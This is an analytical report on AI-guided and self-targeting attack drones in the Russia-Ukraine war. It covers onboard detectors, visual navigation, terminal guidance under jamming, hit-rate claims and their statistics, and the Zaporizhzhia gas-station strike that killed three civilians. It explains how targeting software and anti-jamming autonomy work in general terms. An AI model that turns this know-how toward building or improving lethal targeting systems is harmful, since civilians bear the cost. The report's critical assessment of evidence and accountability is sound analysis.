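# Assuring the behavior of autonomous weapons that run small models on edge hardware

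## What are these weapons, and what do the models inside them do?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, the weapons closest to this are mostly small attack drones and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Each carries an explosive charge, a camera and a small computer that runs at least one neural network. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from numbers learned from examples, called parameters, rather than from rules written by a programmer. The networks in drones are small, with roughly a few million to a few hundred million parameters, and they run on the drone itself, without a link to a data center. Engineers call computers used this way edge hardware.

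The models do narrow jobs. They estimate where the drone is, mark objects in an image and follow one of them. They differ from targeting aids such as Ukraine's Avengers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how Avengers searches drone video for targets within a cloud-based command system and passes them to people, who decide what to do.

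### One flight, from launch to impact

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* lists, in order, the stages of a flight by Ukraine's "middle strike" drones, which reach up to 200 kilometers behind the front. The account comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defense, which is describing its own weapon, but the stages match what manufacturers and reporters describe elsewhere.

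Before launch, people make most of the decisions. They choose the area and the kind of target, and they load satellite pictures of the ground into the drone's memory. Planning software uses intelligence on Russian radars, air defenses and jammers to pick a route with little exposure to them. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, describes routes of more than 1,000 waypoints for the longest flights. One operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone, told the researchers that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for a mission. After takeoff, according to the ministry, an operator controls the middle-strike drone until it reaches a chosen square of the map, where the onboard computer takes over.

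From that point the drone navigates visually, because jamming and false signals make satellite positioning unreliable. The software compares roads, rivers and the shape of the land in camera images with the stored pictures. The best match gives the drone's position, which the software uses to work out the direction to steer. It decides nothing else at this stage, since people have already chosen the destination. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons, identifies a 1980s predecessor, the DSMAC scene-matching system on the American Tomahawk cruise missile. An ordinary camera and a cheap computer can now do a similar job. Mezha reports that Ukrainian military intelligence thinks the Russian V2U attack drone probably navigates this way too, partly because it has only one satellite-positioning module. If a bad match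 gives the drone the wrong position, it will look for its target in the wrong place.

The next step is target recognition. The network that does this, called the detector, receives one image at a time. According to Ultralytics, the developer of the YOLO family of detectors, it outputs a set of boxes around objects, each with a class label and a confidence score. For example, it might output "truck, 0.83" and the position of a box. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold the designers set. In live video, this happens 30 or more times a second.

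The labels come from a fixed list, which for ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on kit that CSIS describes, includes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. The software labels a patch of the image a minivan when it resembles the training pictures of minivans. The output doesn't include who is in the minivan or whether anyone should attack it. Either a pilot watching the video has to settle that, or the people who write the target profile (the description of what the weapon may attack) have to settle it before launch. Ukraine's ministry says that its software also tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. The claim is plausible, but Euromaidan Press reports no error rates for it.

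Tracking begins once there is a box to follow. The tracker uses the target's last known appearance and position to locate it in each new image. Tracking is easier than recognition and needs no label, so a tracker will follow a bus as readily as a tank. In the system made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot's decision at this stage is to flip a switch, and a red square then closes around the target. One algorithm follows the target's movement while another flies the drone, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

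Terminal guidance software uses the target's tracked position in the image and the drone's own motion to steer the last stretch of the flight. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes a test of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. The pilot put a cursor over a moving black S.U.V., selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived from a height of about 215 feet almost to the windshield before he took back control and turned it away. He could do this because the radio link still worked, but if the link fails during the dive, nobody can call off the attack.

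By the time of impact, the model has no decisions left to make, and the effects of the strike are often hard to determine. In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot sent a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, against a warehouse near the village of Borysivka. The drone lost its connection on the way down, kept to its course and exploded against an outer wall. A second drone filmed the hit, but it remained unclear whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers, according to The New York Times. Operators told CSIS that they expect these systems to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that a drone will probably hit the tank, though perhaps not at its weak point.

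### Three degrees of autonomy

These stages look much alike from one weapon to the next. What varies is the point at which a person makes the last decision.

In the simplest systems, a person picks the target and the software stays locked onto it. The Borysivka strike worked this way, and so do Underdog and VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian targeting system. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision in the war. The software can still lose the target or drift onto something beside it, but a person has looked at the intended target first.

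In a second arrangement, the detector draws boxes on the pilot's screen, and the pilot accepts one or none. How much protection this gives depends on what the pilot can see. CSIS describes cheap analog video with poor resolution and signal delays of two to three seconds. If the pilot sees only a gray smudge inside the box, the decision depends on the model nearly as much as it would without a pilot. I expect this to be common at long range.

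In the third arrangement, the software selects a target within a profile that people set in advance, specifying what the weapon may attack and where. In Meduza's account of a Russian strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians on July 6, 2026, an operator programs the drone to fly to the station, and on approach the software picks the final target, such as a propane tank. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that did the same inside a map that a person had drawn. Only this third arrangement clearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, though states dispute exactly which weapons it covers. People still exercise judgment, but they do so earlier, without seeing the scene as the weapon arrives, and a profile that lists only propane tanks does not account for a person standing next to one.

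The same drone can work in more than one of these ways. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on drone autonomy, reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade have said the Bumblebee can operate with or without a pilot. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that on some V2U flights the software only steered the last stretch, after a person had picked the objective. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, because an old-fashioned autopilot can fly to fixed coordinates without an antenna. The degree of autonomy therefore depends on the particular flight and its software settings, so tests in which a pilot chooses the targets are weak evidence about how the same drone behaves without a pilot.

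### Why jamming favors software that selects

Most attack drones receive commands and send back video by radio. A jammer broadcasts strong signals on the same frequencies and drowns out both. CSIS describes two Russian uses of jammers, which place different demands on the drone's designer.

Portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 meters around something valuable. To get through this jamming, a drone only needs software that can stay locked on a target. The pilot picks the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range, and the drone flies the last few hundred meters on its own. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment describes drones that finish their missions this way after the operator loses contact.

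Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and over long distances hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth also block the signal. The link can then fail before the target comes into view, leaving the pilot with no picture from which to choose or confirm a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer complained of a similar problem in the summer of 2024. Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep a connection from launch onward. A drone without a link can still use fixed coordinates to attack a building, but it needs software that can find a truck that may have moved.

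Drones can also avoid jamming by replacing the radio with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Both sides now use such drones, and a person controls them throughout, so jamming does not make self-targeting inevitable. Technicians who work with AI-enhanced drones told The New York Times in 2025 that these weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than ones under skilled human control. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, judged that full autonomy may be possible but is hardly desirable militarily. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, still fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside. Recent events lend her worry some support. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, with drones that use an autonomous guidance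 system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

### The computer on board

All of this software has to run on a computer that a drone can lift, power and cool, and that its owner can afford to lose on every flight. The Jetson Orin, a family of computer modules from the American company NVIDIA, is a common choice. Ukrainian investigators have linked it to four families of Russian weapons, according to DroneXL. CSIS reports that the Vector, a German reconnaissance drone that Ukraine flies, also uses it.

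The Jetson Orin Nano 8GB, a small member of the family, measures 69.6 by 45 millimeters. According to NVIDIA's current specifications, it has 8 gigabytes of memory, draws 7 to 25 watts and performs up to 67 trillion operations a second. On an electric drone, the module and the propellers draw on the same battery, so computing shortens flight time. Nearly all the power the module uses becomes heat. NVIDIA's developer kit, which adds a cooler and a board for the module's connections, measures 100 by 79 by 21 millimeters.

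The module costs $399 in bulk, up from $299, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. Many drones use something cheaper. Kryzhanivska mentions the Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist single-board computer, and a Chinese equivalent for about $100. The Fourth Law's guidance module cost around $50 to $100 with its camera when CSIS described it. Raspberry Pi has raised its prices too, which it attributes in *More memory-driven price rises* (2026) to competition for memory production from the build-out of AI infrastructure.

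A small detector fits easily on such hardware. YOLO26n, the smallest in Ultralytics' current family, has 2.4 million parameters and takes up 9.2 megabytes, according to Qualcomm's *YOLO26-Detection*. It needs about 5.5 billion operations per image. At 30 images a second, that is 165 billion operations a second, or about 0.25% of the Jetson's advertised maximum. Real programs seldom come close to that maximum.

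A cheaper board may have to run the model on its general-purpose processor, which can mean settling for a smaller, less accurate model. In Ultralytics' own measurements on a processor of that kind, YOLO26n took 39 milliseconds per image and the larger YOLO26m took 220, long enough for a truck at 80 kilometers an hour to move almost five meters. YOLO26m scored about 53 points out of 100 on a standard accuracy test, compared with 41 for YOLO26n.

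Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are far larger. Most developers keep parameter counts secret, but Moonshot AI has published the figure for Kimi K3, which scored just below the leading proprietary models on many benchmarks in mid-2026, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at one byte per parameter | Share of a Jetson Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes |
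|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 2.4 million | 2.4 megabytes | 0.03% |
| YOLO26m | 20.4 million | 20.4 megabytes | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | the full memory of 350 modules |

Kimi K3 has more than a million times as many parameters as the small detector, but it is not proportionally better at finding tanks. CSIS reports that the Avengers team found small specialized models analyzed drone footage much more accurately than a single comprehensive one. Developers can also retrain small models quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. However, the small detector can recognize only what is on its list of labels. It can mark a person and a fuel pump, but it cannot work out that the people at the pump are queuing for gasoline.

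This gap may narrow. NVIDIA (2026) has announced a successor module, due in the first half of 2027, that is to have the same 8 gigabytes of memory but run models twice as fast. The company advertises it for compact models that handle both language and images. Whether such models would make a weapon's choices more reliable is an open question.

### Counting mistakes, and what assurance means

Suppose a drone's detector searches an area with 20 military trucks and many civilian vehicles. It marks 18 of the trucks and 6 civilian vans as military trucks. Its detection rate, the share of real targets it finds, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. Each of the 6 vans is a false positive, an object the software wrongly marks as a target. Its precision, the share of marked objects that are real targets, is 18 out of 24, or 75%.

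If the same detector flies over an area with the same traffic but only 2 military trucks, it finds both and again marks the 6 vans. The detection rate is now 100%, but precision has dropped to 2 out of 8, or 25%, even though the model is the same. Low precision is dangerous to bystanders when a weapon attacks what it marks, and precision measured on a test range full of tanks is a poor guide to precision on a road where tanks are rare. Raising the confidence threshold usually removes some false positives, but the detector then misses more real targets.

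Manufacturers also use "precision" for accuracy of aim. CSIS gives ZIR's precision as roughly 90 centimeters, meaning how close the drone comes to the point it aims at. A drone with that precision can still hit the wrong vehicle. Hit rates also don't measure whether the drone chose the right target if they count only whether it reached the object it was locked on.

Assurance is evidence and argument that a system will behave as required under stated conditions. The evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument is the explanation of why those results should hold in use. The conditions have to cover the terrain, weather, light, targets, clutter and enemy countermeasures that the weapon will meet. The Avengers team gathers some of this evidence by counting its models' false positives on a set of images kept out of training. These include tanks in different colors, under camouflage,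 in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

In the NORDA test, the drone caught the black S.U.V. again and again, whatever the driver did. But The New York Times noted that the test took place in daylight, with slow driving, a constant line of sight, no branches or power lines in the way, and no other traffic. The test is decent evidence that the software can follow a lone car across open fields on a clear day, but almost no evidence that it can follow a truck in a column at dusk. Because a person had picked the car, the test also provides no evidence about whether software could have picked the right one.

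## How widely are they used, and how well do they work?

Tens of thousands of Ukrainian attack drones now carry terminal guidance software, but they are still a small minority of the drones in the war. Drones that choose their own targets are even rarer. It is harder to establish how well these weapons work, because nearly every published hit rate comes from a manufacturer or from one unit's first few flights.

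### The numbers in service

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot flies through video goggles. The Institute for the Study of War puts 2025 production at close to three million in Ukraine and around two million in Russia. Counts of AI-equipped drones are much smaller. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. The New York Times reports that NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of 2025. If every module had gone onto an FPV drone built in 2025, they would have equipped under 2% of Ukraine's output that year.

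NORDA has competitors, so the real share was higher. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, wrote that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes AI, mostly terminal guidance, as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, which is hard to reconcile with the counts. A New York Times reporter who visited manufacturers and front-line units over 18 months found that drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

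Orders grew in 2026. In July, the Ukrainian drone maker Skyfall and the Swiss-US company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with built-in terminal guidance, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). The German government is paying for the order, which is about as large as NORDA's total deliveries by the end of 2025. The same month, DroneXL (2026) noted that The Fourth Law's guidance module, previously an add-on kit, was now built into a drone that units can order from the state catalogue with reward points.

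The larger change in 2026 was that AI targeting spread to drones with longer range. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its spread among FPV drones to 2025 and among mid-range drones to 2026, when the mid-range drones began striking Russian supply convoys. The best-known of these is the Hornet, a fixed-wing drone with a two-meter wingspan that costs about $6,000. Its maker, Perennial Autonomy, is the Schmidt venture that also makes the Bumblebee. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet from the spring of 2025, the Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights, and pilots told The New York Times that they had flown thousands more since. A defense source confirmed to the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*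 (Rozouvan, September 2026). The same source said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

The figure of 10,000 comes from one unnamed source, and it shouldn't be read as a count of attacks by autonomous weapons, because accounts differ on whether the operator or the Hornet itself picks the target. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian studies of wreckage, describes an operator who sees the detected objects on a screen and decides which to attack. In *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation republished by Modern Ghana, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said that the drone can select a truck or an armored vehicle by itself, even without a connection, but added that the precise role of AI remained unclear. The operator may choose the target on some flights and the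 drone on others. Perennial Autonomy declined to comment on the drone's piloting system.

Ukraine also uses AI in interceptors, drones that chase other drones. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes one that shot down a Russian Shahed, a long-range attack drone, in Kharkiv region. The operator clicked on the target in the software, and the interceptor flew to it, recognized it and steered into it. Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that 95% of the process was automated, but he was announcing a single combat trial, and the figure doesn't measure how often the interceptor succeeds. Merops, Perennial Autonomy's interceptor, has a longer record. Militarnyi's *Pentagon to Buy $500 Million Worth of AI Drones Tested in Ukraine* reports a claim by the company Twentyfour Industries that Merops systems have helped destroy more than 4,000 Russian drones, but doesn't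 give the number of launches. Interception is probably easier to automate than attacks on ground targets, because the target is flying against open sky and a mistaken lock there is less likely to kill a bystander than one on a road.

### Russian drones with computers on board

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's systems comes from wreckage, usually by way of Ukrainian military intelligence. The agency says the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets," according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War described a drone that closely resembles the V2U, with a Jetson module and wings painted in different colors so that the drones can recognize one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in groups of two to six. Even 50 a day is less than 1%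 of Russia's FPV production that year, which averaged about 5,500 a day.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. As evidence, the study cites the drones' lack of parts for operator control, a computer powerful enough to run the software, and the drones' behavior, including independent target selection. The behavior is the strongest evidence, since a missing antenna proves little by itself. But observers who see a drone turn toward a truck have to infer why it turned.

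The evidence on other Russian drones is thinner. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence told UNITED24 Media that it had found a Jetson computer in a Shahed variant numbered MS001, but described the drone's AI capabilities only as potential. The Institute for the Study of War has reported that Russia also has Shaheds that chase moving targets using a camera and a radio link, so a person may be steering a Shahed that follows a vehicle. TechRadar describes a Molniya, another Russian attack drone, that struck a Ukrainian facility and had a camera and an onboard computer but no visible control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said that only the V2U had previously had this setup, and he thinks Russia is using the V2U to train its neural network. None of these accounts includes a hit rate. A computer in the wreckage shows what software a drone could have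 run, but the drone may not have run it on its last flight.

### Why analysts found full autonomy rare

In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Three months later the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) still described AI mainly as an aid to guidance and tracking, with people keeping the lethal decisions. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts and found no weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot. However, one interviewee, a mathematician who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had this capability but did not use it widely.

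Some of the disagreement is about how to define autonomy. CSIS defined it as the ability to accomplish goals with little or no supervision "in complex and unpredictable environments." A drone that flies to a map square and dives into the first thing its detector labels a truck doesn't meet that definition, but it is still an autonomous weapon. Simple software can therefore produce an autonomous weapon long before anyone builds a drone that copes well with unexpected situations.

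Secrecy is another reason for caution about the 2025 findings. A report that Ukraine had tested self-targeting drones near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 became public only in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Even so, later assessments have not reversed those findings. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that such drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them were plausible within a few years.

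### The reported hit rates

The most quoted figure is for TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module, which takes over for roughly the last 500 meters. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the company's chief executive, told the Kyiv Independent that the module had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. He was describing preliminary results, and the article gives neither the number of flights nor the dates. The newsletter ukrainesarmsmonitor presents a hit rate of around 80% as the module's general performance in combat, rather than as one brigade's preliminary result. The company's other figures are less precise. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) reports that the module raises success rates 2 to 5 times. Two months later, as the drone maker Vyriy began mass-producing FPV drones with TFL-1, Azhnyuk gave Litnarovych a range of 2 to 4 times.

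Two units have given success counts, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarizes reporting by Le Monde. In one unit's trial, the first 10 launches all hit their targets, including some in places that radio signals could not reach, and the unit ordered 30 more modules. A pilot in the 412th Nemesis brigade said roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. An engineer there called reliable performance "extremely difficult," especially when drones without advanced cameras have to recognize soldiers on foot.

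CSIS offers a broader estimate, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed with these figures. Their agreement is better evidence than one company's word, but they work in the same small industry, and a count of flights would be stronger evidence. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS's interviewees said that highly skilled pilots typically hit on 30–50% of missions without autonomous navigation, so a rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their usual rate.

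Other figures of "80%" measure different things. A Russian Telegram channel gives the Hornet, an American drone, a success rate above 80%. The channel has no reason to advertise the drone, but its figure may be too high because Russian observers are more likely to notice drones that reach a road than those that crash on the way. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each one. Those percentages appear to be confidence scores. A model can assign 90% confidence to a wrong label, so measuring its accuracy requires checking its labels against what the vehicles actually were.

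### The soldiers' doubts

Technicians told The New York Times that these weapons were brittle and less accurate than skilled pilots. One of the technicians, a captain in the Khartia brigade who is responsible for introducing the technology, compared progress to climbing the Empire State Building and said they were on the first floor. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that in trials at the front, sharp-eyed pilots often found targets the AI had overlooked. The model had trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, he said, "and it still misses quite a lot."

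In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but on small quadcopters it had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras could not recognize a target 500 meters away. By that summer, NORDA had increased the lock range of its Underdog system from 400 to 2,000 meters. The two accounts can both be true, because Underdog only has to track a target the pilot has picked, not recognize it.

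Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition lock onto an armored vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Shumlianskyi mentions reports that Hornets missed their targets in automatic dives because the software did not account for small obstacles.

But a pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that a strike 20 kilometers away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without AI guidance. His account is believable, and it fits with the doubts. Software that holds a lock through jamming can make a hit probable when the strike would otherwise certainly fail, but a good pilot with a clear picture still does better than the software.

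### What a few flights can show

Luck can strongly affect the results of a small sample. A drone that hits on 8 of 10 flights has an observed hit rate of 80%. A drone with a true rate of only 44% would hit on 8 or more flights in about 1 of every 40 series of ten, and a drone with a true rate just over 97% would hit on 8 or fewer about equally often. Statisticians call the range between these two rates a 95% confidence interval, and true rates outside it are hard to reconcile with the result.

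| Hits | Flights | Observed hit rate | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 80 | 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

The second and third rows match the two units' reports on TFL-1, if "roughly half" means 10 of 20. If the true rate were the same in both units, a gap that wide would appear in only about one in a hundred comparisons. The gap probably had a cause other than luck, such as the jamming, the terrain, the pilots or the choice of targets. The same module can evidently be excellent in one place and mediocre in another, and an average over many brigades would not show this.

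The intervals also assume that every flight has the same chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. In war, one new jammer can disrupt a week of flights, so the real uncertainty is wider than the intervals in the table.

Luck is unlikely to explain the reported jump from 20% to 80%. Even with only ten flights before and ten after, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. But other things may have changed along with the software. For example, a unit might hit 10% of targets protected by jammers and 60% of the rest. If it flies 80 missions against protected targets and 20 against the rest, it scores 20 hits in 100. Suppose it then receives modules that have no effect, and its commander saves them for promising missions, 10 against protected targets and 90 against the rest. The unit now scores 55 hits in 100. Ruling this out would require comparing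 similar missions with and without the module, ideally with modules assigned to drones at random. None of the reports on TFL-1 describes such a comparison.

The reported hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Terminal guidance starts only once a drone is close enough to lock on. If 100 drones take off, 50 achieve a lock and 40 hit, the manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80%, while the brigade sees 40%.

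The best public record of ordinary FPV flights shows how much the success rate depends on what is counted. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives statistics that Jajcay kept during six months on a Ukrainian team whose drones had no AI guidance. In 43% of sorties, the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded, which was his standard for a hit. In about another 10%, the drone reached the target but the charge failed to explode, so counting those as hits would raise the rate to about 53%. Including missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming lowers the rate to between 20% and 30%. Most of the sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, which Jajcay considered a poor use of the drones.

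The published figures often come from people with something to sell. Tech.eu reported The Fourth Law's claim along with news of its fundraising. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded Perennial Autonomy a contract worth up to $500 million for Merops, Bumblebee and Hornet drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Awards $500M to Perennial Autonomy for Counter-Drone Interceptors Proven in Ukraine* (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing drove much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones. Military units also choose what to show, and they have little reason to post misses. France 24 worked from 13 strike videos that Ukrainian units had posted.

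The claimed gains are still possible. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the sorties in Jajcay's records. If terminal guidance had saved all of them and each had hit its target, his team's hit rate would have risen 1.7-fold, from 43% to 74%, which is within the range that CSIS reports. Only a unit with a hit rate of 25% or less can improve fourfold, though CSIS's interviewees said that most FPV missions do start that low.

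## Which strikes by self-targeting drones are documented, and what went wrong?

The best-documented strike by a self-targeting drone took place on July 6, 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The evidence suggests that people chose a civilian target and that the drone's navigation then failed. Nothing indicates that the detector mistook one object for another. The evidence for other cases is weaker: a drone maker's account of a test near Chasiv Yar in about 2024, a former minister's remark about strikes in Crimea, and a few lines in a UN report on Libya.

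### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone that looks like a model airplane and has a declared range of up to 40 kilometers. Russia launches up to 10 of them a day toward Zaporizhzhia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected*. An operator normally flies the Molniya by radio, but Russia also has a version with no control antenna, only a camera and an onboard computer. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026.

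The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which sent out radio signals, according to Meduza's summary of the New York Times investigation. People had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, and its software was to pick the exact target once it was close, most likely the propane tanks. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, attributes this description to drone experts and Ukrainian military officials.

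The drone did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station. It hit a wall and exploded, throwing shrapnel across the area. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, tried to run and later died in the hospital. The blast also killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

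### What the wreckage shows

Ukrainian forensic investigators, drone experts and military officials examined debris from this attack and others in the city, including largely intact drones that had failed to explode. Air defense commanders first suspected that software was choosing the targets because the drones had no antennas and carried Jetson Orin modules. The unencrypted files on one module then convinced them. Investigators could view the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course, and they said they could also read code that showed which types of object the drone was meant to recognize and attack, including propane tanks.

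Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two drones. The reporters photographed the module inside each, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

| Finding | Who has vouched for it | Would a drone flying to fixed coordinates leave the same trace? |
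|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Ukrainian officials, who showed reporters two other wrecks | Yes |
| No radio signals from the group | Ukrainian officials | Yes |
| Jetson Orin module | Ukrainian officials, and Nvidia from photographs of two other wrecks | Yes, if it navigated by camera |
| Stored terrain images | Ukrainian officials | Yes, if it navigated by camera |
| Target types in the code | Ukrainian officials | Probably not |

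In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, which could be using it only for navigation. The main evidence that the Zaporizhzhia drones chose their own targets is the target types in the code, which the public knows about only from Ukrainian officials.

Their account is fairly credible, because the part that outsiders could check was correct and because Ukraine, which also tests self-targeting drones, has little reason to invent a scandal about them. Propane tanks are not among the 80 kinds of everyday object labeled in COCO, the public image collection on which developers commonly train general-purpose detectors, so someone had to gather or generate pictures of propane tanks and train a model on them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the drone was "trained in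 virtual reality to track specific objects", which suggests that at least some of the pictures were computer-generated.

It is less certain that the files came from the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the unencrypted module was from the Zaporizhzhia attack, but an explosion that killed three people would probably have damaged the computer on board. The investigators may have read a module from another drone in the group. This makes no difference if all six drones ran the same software, but that is an assumption.

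Serhii Beskrestnov, the adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, said that an autonomous Molniya that Ukrainian crews shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit that detonates the drone when someone opens the top cover. It seems strange to protect a drone that way and leave its files readable, though a hastily assembled experimental weapon might well have both features. Beskrestnov also said that Russia is testing a Molniya controlled through a fiber-optic cable, so investigators will have to look for a cable before drawing conclusions from a missing antenna.

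Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The wreckage is strong evidence of an experimental program, but weaker evidence of what a particular drone's software did in the last seconds of its flight.

### Target choice, recognition and navigation

Three faults could lead a self-targeting drone to kill civilians. People may send it against a civilian target. The model may misidentify an object, for example by labeling a bus a military truck. Or the navigation may fail, causing the drone to explode somewhere nobody intended.

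There is good evidence that people chose a civilian target. Local air defense officials told Kramer that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as at military recruitment centers. The officials could not explain the choice, but gas stations may be convenient test targets because they appear on public maps, never move and look much alike. A model cannot start attacking propane tanks by accident, because someone has to include them in its training and enter the route to the station. This does not settle whether the law of war could ever permit that target profile.

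There is no comparable evidence of misrecognition. A detector that mistook a white van or a water tank for a propane tank would have steered the drone into it, but this drone hit a wall. The software may still have misclassified something on or near the building as a tank. Ruling that out would require a record of the flight, including the final camera images, the boxes the detector drew and the position the drone had calculated. The terrain images and target types show only what people had prepared the drone to do. Nothing published suggests that the software selected the three people who died as targets.

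Navigation failed in the sense that the drone hit a building on its way to the station, but the cause is unclear. Visual navigation may have put the drone some meters to one side of its planned path. The route may have passed too close to the building, which would be a planning mistake rather than a software error. The drone may also have turned too wide or been pushed by wind. It probably crashed before settling into its final dive, because a straight path to a tank the camera can see has no building in it. If so, the detector may never have selected a target.

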